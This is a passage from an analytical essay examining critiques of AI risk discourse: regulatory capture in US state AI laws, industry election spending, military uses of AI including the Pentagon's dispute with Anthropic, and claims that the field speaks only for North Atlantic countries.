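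In Illinois, OpenAI came to support SB 315, a transparency bill that provides for frameworks and audits. It also backed SB 3444, which Fortune (2026) describes as protecting developers from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. That protection would apply even if AI had helped someone make or use a nuclear or biological weapon. Anthropic opposed SB 3444. A transparency law costs OpenAI little, but a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could ruin it, so its position looks much more like the mine owner's than the airline's.

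A company facing fifty different state laws has a reasonable case for wanting a single federal one, but it also has an obvious interest in that law being weak. Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, and WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz among the group's partners, though partners may not share all its positions. OpenAI preferred a federal framework, but its representative told Illinois senators that aligned laws in three large states could set a national direction. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market.

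Attempts to get rid of the state laws without replacing them have failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

Anthropic fits the bootlegger's role better than any other company. It was already publishing a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law mostly required its competitors to do what it had chosen to do. WIRED quotes its representative as saying that SB 315 would help set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". But the competitors who would have to change most are other large companies, such as Meta and xAI, so if the laws shift any advantage, they shift it among incumbents. A cautious company may also want such a law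 for a decent reason, because without one it loses business to rivals that skip the precautions.

### What 17 experts feared

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts about regulatory capture in US AI policy. They did so early in 2024, before any of the American laws had passed. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of American and European think tanks. The team did not contact anyone who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

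Their definition of capture requires that industry influenced a policy and that the policy goes against the public interest. A good law that companies lobbied for therefore isn't capture. Whether SB 53 counts depends partly on whether the danger it addresses is real, so people who agree on who supported it can still disagree about whether it is capture.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it as important |
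|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One thought AI companies hadn't yet turned their products into a business worth defending. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter to anyone facing "billion-dollar training runs". A former congressional staffer described a version of the bootlegger's strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that it has little to change while its competitors have to catch up.

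The experts' comments on agenda-setting are awkward for the critique. They said companies told policymakers that regulation would mean losing the race with China, that safety and innovation were opposed, and that open-source software drives growth. One expert said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and say that the engineers who build the systems aren't afraid of them. These insiders were using their authority over lay people, as the critique claims insiders do, but to say that the danger was small.

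One of the experts' examples does support the critics. The experts worried that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, were setting the agenda for regulation. About a year and a half after the interviews, SB 53 required large developers to publish similar documents. Companies that take the danger seriously thus helped shape the safety law, and legislators chose a form those companies could easily comply with.

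Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at that point. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had, and they question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests, citing both Andreessen and Altman. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited some of the experts through personal contacts. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, a research organisation whose AI work Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, so a sceptic might want other researchers to repeat the study.

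A larger study by much sharper critics of the industry found a similar pattern. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies and governments weaken or escape regulation, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. All three are arguments against regulation rather than warnings of catastrophe. As Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, the count can't show how common capture is, because newspapers choose which stories to print.

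They also describe how the EU drafted its code of practice, which tells makers of general-purpose models how to comply with the AI Act. Companies took part in the drafting, and the code grew weaker over successive drafts until its protections for human rights became optional. The code still kept a chapter on severe risks from the largest models, which supports a narrower form of the distraction argument. But the companies had lobbied against heavy duties in general, so this doesn't show that fear of extinction weakened the code.

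### Lobbyists and elections

Industry has far more lobbyists than its critics do. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of people lobbying Washington on AI rose by 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. The newer AI companies spend less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. For 2024, Meta disclosed about $24 million in US federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, and a good deal of Meta's was not about AI.

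The AI industry split into two camps for the 2026 midterm elections and put money into super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

In 2023 Andreessen accused AI chief executives of seeking regulation to form a cartel. By 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were both funding Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

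Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to it, which opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists another $30 million for the nonprofit from undisclosed sources. Up to June, the safety camp had spent more than the opponents of regulation, nearly $28 million against $22 million, by a count in Fortune (2026). Supporters of regulation therefore also have substantial funding, and some of it comes from the AI industry, so the safety campaign is not fully independent of the companies it wants to regulate.

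| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Over $4 million for Darline Graham | None reported | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | None reported | Buckhout lost in November |
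| Colorado 8th District | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |

Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, although Bores's defeat looked like a punishment for co-writing the RAISE Act. Most of the November figures come from Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). She puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Stan has $4.8 million. Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline".

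These results are a poor measure of the money's effect. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so Republicans supported by either camp were likely to do badly. Wins can be just as uninformative. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats that its candidates would have won anyway, though donations to safe candidates may still buy goodwill.

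Campaign spending can also deter legislators without changing an election result. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores may decide not to write an AI bill. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as part of the purpose. Meta's two dormant committees hold $65 million between them, which can worry candidates even while it goes unspent. The threat has weakened since June. Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left of about $100 million.

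### The same complaint with opposite remedies

Left-wing critics and deregulators both say, often in nearly the same words, that large AI companies have too much influence over the officials who write the rules. Andreessen concludes that governments should leave AI alone and let start-ups compete. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI policy should be openly anti-capitalist, with redistribution and democratic control of the infrastructure. Wei and colleagues suggest more modest changes, including technical experts on the government's own staff, funding for research outside industry, and fuller disclosure of lobbying.

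The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. Repealing safety law would help newcomers if companies were using it to keep them out. But the record from 2023 to 2026 mostly shows large companies trying to prevent rules, narrow them or limit their own liability, so deregulation would give them what they asked for. It also wouldn't do much for competition at the top of the market, because the cost of chips and data centres keeps out far more companies than the cost of a safety report.

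The deregulators' warning is more convincing when applied to rules that nobody has passed yet. Requiring a licence for every powerful model would let officials choose who competes, and the companies that already held licences would have every reason to seek the favour of those officials. A ban on superintelligence, like the one in Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill, carries less of that risk because there would be no licence to win, though companies would still fight over what counted as superintelligence. The present laws are too weak to help incumbents much, but they may also be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, and companies would gain much more from shaping a law strong enough to prevent one. People who want strong safety rules therefore have their own reason to care about who writes the definitions and who pays the experts.

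## Does fear of catastrophe serve military interests?

Fear of AI could strengthen the armed forces even without a safety law. A government that believes a machine could end civilisation may also believe it could win a war, and want to own it first. Carrico suspected something like this when he compared talk of existential risk to the war on terror. He had no military AI programme to point to, but critics now have several. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that US forces were using Anthropic's tools in operations in Iran by March 2026. By then, however, the Pentagon was trying to replace Anthropic, one of the companies that warn most about catastrophe.

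### Forecasters with military clients

Much of the modern study of catastrophe began as military work. In 1945 the US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND at the Douglas Aircraft Company to think about future wars. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948, with the Air Force as its main client. Its researchers developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. In an early exercise, experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest at first, and about twice the lowest by the end.

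The physicist Herman Kahn made this kind of work famous. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he tabulated possible outcomes, from 2 million dead and an economy that recovers in one year to 160 million dead and a recovery that takes a century. He argued that a country could limit its losses by preparing, so it should build shelters and be ready to fight. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, where he used scenarios to forecast economic growth as well as war.

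Kahn's clients could use his forecasts to justify spending more on defence, but fear of nuclear weapons also led to limits on them, such as the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the Cold War to argue for a new détente between the United States and China, based on AI arms control. Today's AI forecasters still use scenarios and expert surveys, but those methods don't show whether their work favours military spending or arms control.

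In 2002, a report published by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce linked transhumanist hopes to military planning more directly. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, discussed combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, and put health, education and national security in one programme. Its security proposals included uncrewed combat vehicles, brain-machine interfaces, and ways to improve soldiers' performance without drugs.

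The editors wanted human enhancement to become a national research priority, but Congress never created such a programme. A 2003 nanotechnology law mentioned enhanced intelligence and AI beyond human capacity only as social concerns for officials to consider. In 2004 a European Commission expert group rejected the American emphasis on re-engineering people. Military research continued separately. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already funding brain-machine links, and one of its officials described that work in the 2002 volume.

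The volume is good evidence that transhumanists and military planners wanted some of the same machines. But we can infer little from it about AI risk discourse, because its contributors were mostly hopeful and the army would pay to make soldiers more alert whether or not anyone feared extinction.

### How an issue becomes a threat to survival

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998), explains how fear might help justify exceptional measures. A speaker with some authority says that something people value won't survive without immediate action. If the audience accepts this claim, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secret spending or emergency powers. Without that acceptance, the speaker has only attempted securitisation.

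The theory can't be used to tell whether the threat is real. A minister who declares an emergency because a dam is about to burst is securitising the dam, and may be right to do so. Buzan and his colleagues still generally preferred ordinary politics, because emergencies cut short debate.

| Speaker | What is under threat | Main audience | Exceptional measure | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Humanity | Governments and the public | A worldwide halt, enforced by treaty | No |
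| Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States and its allies | US security officials | A government project to build superintelligence | Not as a single project |
| Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | American troops | Courts and contractors | Treating an American AI company as a security risk | One court said yes, another no |

Whether fear of AI serves military interests depends mostly on whom people fear for. Someone who fears for their country has a reason to arm it, while someone who fears for humanity has a reason to restrain every army, including their own. The political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears argued that great powers tend to neglect threats to humanity because each sees its rival as the more urgent danger. Fear of AI would therefore serve military interests best if people began by fearing for humanity and officials turned that into fear for the country.

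### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's essay "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is a good test case because it starts with a danger to everyone and ends with extraordinary powers to prevent it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world that can't reliably prevent crime by individuals, can't reliably solve global problems, and contains people with widely varying motives.

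Bostrom's best-known example is a nuclear bomb that anybody could make at home. If only one person in ten million would use it, a world of eight billion people would have 800 bombers, and police who acted after an explosion would be too late. This is why he describes the system in which everyone wears a camera and microphone. He also considers slowing dangerous research, changing people's motives and building stronger global governance.

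He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that such a system could entrench a tyranny. He adds that even building the capacity for total surveillance is dangerous, because somebody might later use it.

Police and intelligence agencies have the most to gain from Bostrom's remedy. Armies might lose, because another of his examples is a weapon that gives powerful states a reason to strike first, and his solution is a global authority that can overrule those states. The danger is that a government could adopt the surveillance, which requires only its own police, and ignore the global governance, which would require it to give up power. Many states were collecting data on a vast scale before Bostrom wrote, so his essay would justify surveillance more than cause it.

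### The case for getting there first

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, openly used the danger of superintelligence to argue for national power. He extrapolated trends in computing power and training methods and concluded that AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He argued that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year, giving whoever had them a military lead like the one US-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. He thought the laboratories' security was too weak to keep their secrets from China, so he expected the government to step in with something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in the future he predicts.

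He also argued that a large lead helps safety because it gives a country time to stop and test its systems. This is sound if the lead stays the same, but a sprint may shrink it. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and plans to spend six of them on safety. If its sprint frightens China into closing eight months of the gap, four months are left, and the United States must cut its testing or lose the lead.

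In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that an alliance of democracies build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The alliance would then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In January 2026 he added that democracies needed a hard line against their own abuses of AI.

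*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects a secret crash programme because rivals would notice it. Its central idea is deterrence by sabotage. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, they could hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Knowing this, no state would try to build such AI. The paper also recommends keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making drones and chips domestically.

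Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known 2023 statement on extinction. Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, at the time. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) reports that a venture belonging to Schmidt, a former head of Google, had already begun testing drone prototypes on the front lines in Ukraine. A researcher who fears extinction and two businessmen who could profit from defence spending are therefore recommending the same policy, which is close to what the critique describes. But the deterrence they propose would limit what the United States could safely build as well as what China could, and their argument for it isn't a request for more weapons.

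### Chips

These arguments have come closest to policy in export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Companies needed a licence to sell China chips above set performance levels, including chips made in foreign factories with American technology. The government cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses.

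Those controls came weeks before ChatGPT and months before the open letters on extinction. But people close to the risk field had helped prepare them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where researchers argued for limits on chip-making equipment. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute and later served in the Biden White House. This link between the risk field and national security policy is better documented than any based on resemblances between texts. It is still unclear how much difference the field made, since rivalry with China was reason enough for the controls.

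The incumbents were divided over chip exports to China. Anthropic argued for strong controls, which would also slow its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia lobbied against them because it wanted to sell the chips. Despite fears of China, President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell one of its powerful chips there in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### What the critics say

The most technical criticism is *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. In older safety engineering, somebody decides how much risk is acceptable before a dangerous system goes into use. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI laboratories and safety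 organisations have replaced such thresholds with vaguer tests of their own. They say that fear of losing an arms race and speculation about extinction make it seem reasonable to deploy unreliable models in the military, where mistakes can kill people.

This criticism doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A general could agree with it, because unreliable software endangers the army that uses it. It is more convincing about the arms race than about extinction. Somebody who thinks advanced AI may escape human control has an obvious reason not to connect it to weapons. Deployment looks safe to them only if they also believe that China will build it anyway.

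Csernatoni and colleagues argue more broadly that apocalyptic and utopian stories about AI make its military use seem inevitable and hide the interests of states and companies. Their essay collection, which grew out of a research seminar in The Hague, describes how Silicon Valley habits such as moving fast and accepting failure have spread into military thinking. It doesn't separate the effect of apocalyptic stories from that of ordinary sales talk. A company that says its drone will win battles also makes the use of AI in war seem inevitable, without predicting catastrophe.

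Some of the sharpest objections to the AI race came from within the field of AI risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that merely talking about an AI race could make one more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he found little good evidence at the time for the claim that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, since Chinese policy appeared to put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. He argued that the claim made cooperation harder and gave companies an excuse to resist regulation.

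American policy in 2026 gives some support to the last point. Ferguson describes an executive order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before their release. Trump postponed it in May, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way. In June he signed a weaker version. The argument about racing China helped weaken a safety measure in this case, so people who fear catastrophe can't count on it to help them, even if some of them made it popular.

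### From bans to contracts

In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons. Within seven years, most large AI developers had relaxed their rules.

| Company | Change in its rules | Military or national security work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, June 2025 |
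| Meta | Opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors in November 2024 | Work with the weapons maker Anduril on headsets for soldiers |
| Google | Dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Loosened its terms for national security users but kept two bans | Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, July 2025 |

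When Google changed its principles, two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. This is Amodei's argument without the appeal to catastrophe, and it was enough for Google to justify the change. Money was probably also a motive. $200 million is a small sum for Google, but a supplier may hope for much larger contracts later.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

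The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 it told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

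In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and did not mention extinction. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a full picture of anybody's life. He objected only to the present technology for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable.

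| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announces that it is a supply chain risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally applies the label under two separate laws |
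| 27 August | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic on the first law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington, D.C., rules for the Pentagon on the second, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to hear the case again |

In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism and trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The government's lawyers later described a much narrower restriction, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

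The first law concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a military system. The California court found that once the Pentagon had a model, Anthropic couldn't switch it off, alter it or see what the Pentagon asked it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two bans. The court also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security if it did not give in, and that a senior official, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close". It concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

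The Washington court considered a broader law from 2018. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without bad intentions, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

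The label under the second law therefore remains in force. Anthropic has requested a new hearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

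Michael said in September that the military had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Claude to other models, and that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the military had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

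### Two readings of the dispute

A critic can read this history as confirmation that fear of catastrophe serves military interests. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and their company was the first advanced AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Amodei justified this by citing the danger from autocratic states. He supported operational planning and cyber operations, and he wanted to keep working for the military even after the ultimatum. On this reading, talk of danger made a defence supplier look responsible, and the military lost nothing from the two bans because other companies took over the work. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, whose writer considers AI a threat to humanity, describes it as unsurprising that OpenAI and xAI stepped forward so quickly.

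On the opposite reading, fear restrained the military, or at least one of its suppliers. Anthropic gave up a contract and risked losing customers who also worked for the Pentagon. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity, and it did win praise, but it could have sought publicity in less risky ways than fighting the president. The competitors that replaced it had raised only objections the Pentagon could accept, if any.

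Each reading explains a different part of Anthropic's conduct. Fear of autocracies with powerful AI helps explain why it worked for the military, while worry about unreliable and oppressive uses explains the limits it set on that work. The weapons ban rested on the kind of engineering judgement that Khlaaf and Myers West say the industry has abandoned. The surveillance that Anthropic banned is much closer to Bostrom's remedy for catastrophe than to the catastrophes he fears.

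The dispute counts most clearly against the idea that the Pentagon relies on warnings of catastrophe. Hegseth's January order had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He wanted to use Anthropic's model without accepting the company's worries, and he treated Anthropic itself as the threat that justified exceptional measures.

### Rivalry and profit

Most of the military's interest in AI is older than the public alarm about extinction. Marijn Hoijtink, in Csernatoni and colleagues' collection, traces the present closeness between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon to a strategy under President Obama for keeping America's military lead. The strategy funded new offices, including one in Silicon Valley. Project Maven began in 2017, and its software later helped Ukraine fight Russia. Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, said he wanted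 to make the country the world's laboratory for new technology.

Rivalry between states and the hope of profit would have produced a good deal of military AI even if nobody had ever heard of existential risk. A general who has watched cheap drones destroy tanks has reason to want more of them, whatever he thinks about superintelligence, and start-ups will make them if they can find a customer. The risk field may still have affected which policies governments chose, as it may have done with chips, or how much they thought was at stake.

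Some people in the field also tried to limit military AI. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The campaign shared its aim with humanitarian groups that feared mainly for civilians, and it seems unlikely to have served military interests.

### Talks about limits

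Governments have discussed such limits too. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covered the most dangerous military use of AI, but not drones or targeting software.

Talks on autonomous weapons began at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014. In July 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, while the United States preferred nonbinding guidelines.

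The next month the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Its stated purpose was to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people, which is ordinary military rivalry. Replicator was compatible with the talks, because people can supervise drones or approve their targets. But the Pentagon planned to field the systems within two years, and diplomats had already been discussing rules for them for nine.

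## Does AI risk discourse speak only for the North Atlantic?

Many countries joined the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but few of them could build such weapons on the scale the Pentagon planned. Advanced AI is just as concentrated, with companies in the United States and China building nearly all of it. Most of the people who warn about it full time live in the United States or Britain, and critics object that they speak for humanity without consulting most of the world's people.

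The objection is that people in a few rich countries decide what counts as AI risk, that their idea of catastrophe leaves out peoples whose worlds colonisers have already destroyed, and that their remedies would leave the same countries in charge. The attitude it criticises can be called North Atlantic exceptionalism, the assumption that the fears, hopes and leadership of North America and Western Europe stand for those of humanity. Carrico similarly complained that "North Atlantic consumers" mistook their own good fortune for accelerating technology.

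Each claim needs its own evidence. Where a committee's members come from doesn't determine whether they are right about a danger to everyone, or whether they will recommend leaving AI to the US government.

### Who defines the risk

The best-known organisations are still in or near Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, where Cremer and Kemp placed most of the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR and Redwood Research are in Berkeley, and Apollo Research is in London. Smaller groups exist elsewhere, such as Concordia AI in Beijing and the ILINA Program in Nairobi.

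Computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, of the capacity in the large AI clusters it could identify, the United States had about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent. Its list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the shares are rough. Researchers at Oxford counted just 32 countries with data centres built for AI, and found almost none in Africa or South America.

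Official bodies are more varied. The narrowest is a network of government institutes for testing AI models, which began in 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AISI, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya is the only African member. China is not a member, and neither is any country in Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Britain coordinates the network, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

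More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and Kenya, nominated advisers. But the advisers only commented on drafts, and the writers had the final say over the text. Bengio chaired the work, and the British institute provided the secretariat.

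The UN's scientific panel on AI has the widest membership of any expert body. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reports that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and that the General Assembly approved them 117 to two. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two American and two German nominations, alongside others from Nigeria, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal and Uganda. Members don't represent their governments, and a scientist can spend a whole career outside their country of citizenship, so the list is only a rough guide to where the panel's ideas come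 from.

India's AI Impact Summit, also held in February 2026, was the fourth in a series that began in Britain and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that more than 100 countries sent representatives. The leaders of Brazil, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka came, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardly anybody came from China, because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, but China endorsed the final declaration.

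The claim that a few rich countries define the risk is therefore mostly right about the research and out of date about the official bodies. But even a panel with members from every region has to review existing studies, and people in Berkeley and London wrote many of them.

### Whose world has already ended?

*Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (Mitchell and Chaudhury, 2020) argues that popular and academic writers on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse are motivated by "the task of securing white futures" rather than a general concern for the future. It turns instead to the more just futures that Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour have imagined. *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* (Ali, 2019) similarly treats talk of existential risk from AI as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance when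 others challenge it.

One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is the economist Robin Hanson. In a 2008 book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, he discussed underground refuges where a few people might survive a global disaster. The survivors couldn't run an industrial economy, so he proposed to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers" and subsistence farmers. He added that they would need enough discipline to wait peacefully until it was safe to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury write that he "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that white society can grow back.

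In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire such people, as a hiker might hire a guide, and to pay them enough that they would consent. He also asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. He is right that the passage doesn't propose force, and Mitchell and Chaudhury's reading offers no good answer to his question. A milder criticism still holds, because Hanson wrote of stocking a refuge with living people and their tools, and assumed that their descendants would redevelop industry, but didn't ask whether they would want to.

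The charge about motive is even harder to support against the whole genre. A few revealing passages can't show why hundreds of scientists fear extinction. A measure that prevented extinction would also save everyone, whatever its designers thought about race. International relations scholars Chipato and Chandler criticize the alternative futures too, warning that hopeful Black, Indigenous and decolonial visions can bring back the modern habits of governance and assimilation they are meant to escape.

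Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a better argument in *Calamity Theory* (2021), because it addresses a definition instead of a motive. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers only threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" as a whole or to its long-term potential. In CAPAS's *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, Schuster points out that genocides count as catastrophes on this definition but not as existential ones. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that some 56 million people in the Americas, about nine-tenths of the population, had died by 1600 after Europeans arrived. For many of those peoples it was the end of the world, but it wasn't an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because humanity survived and continued to develop technology.

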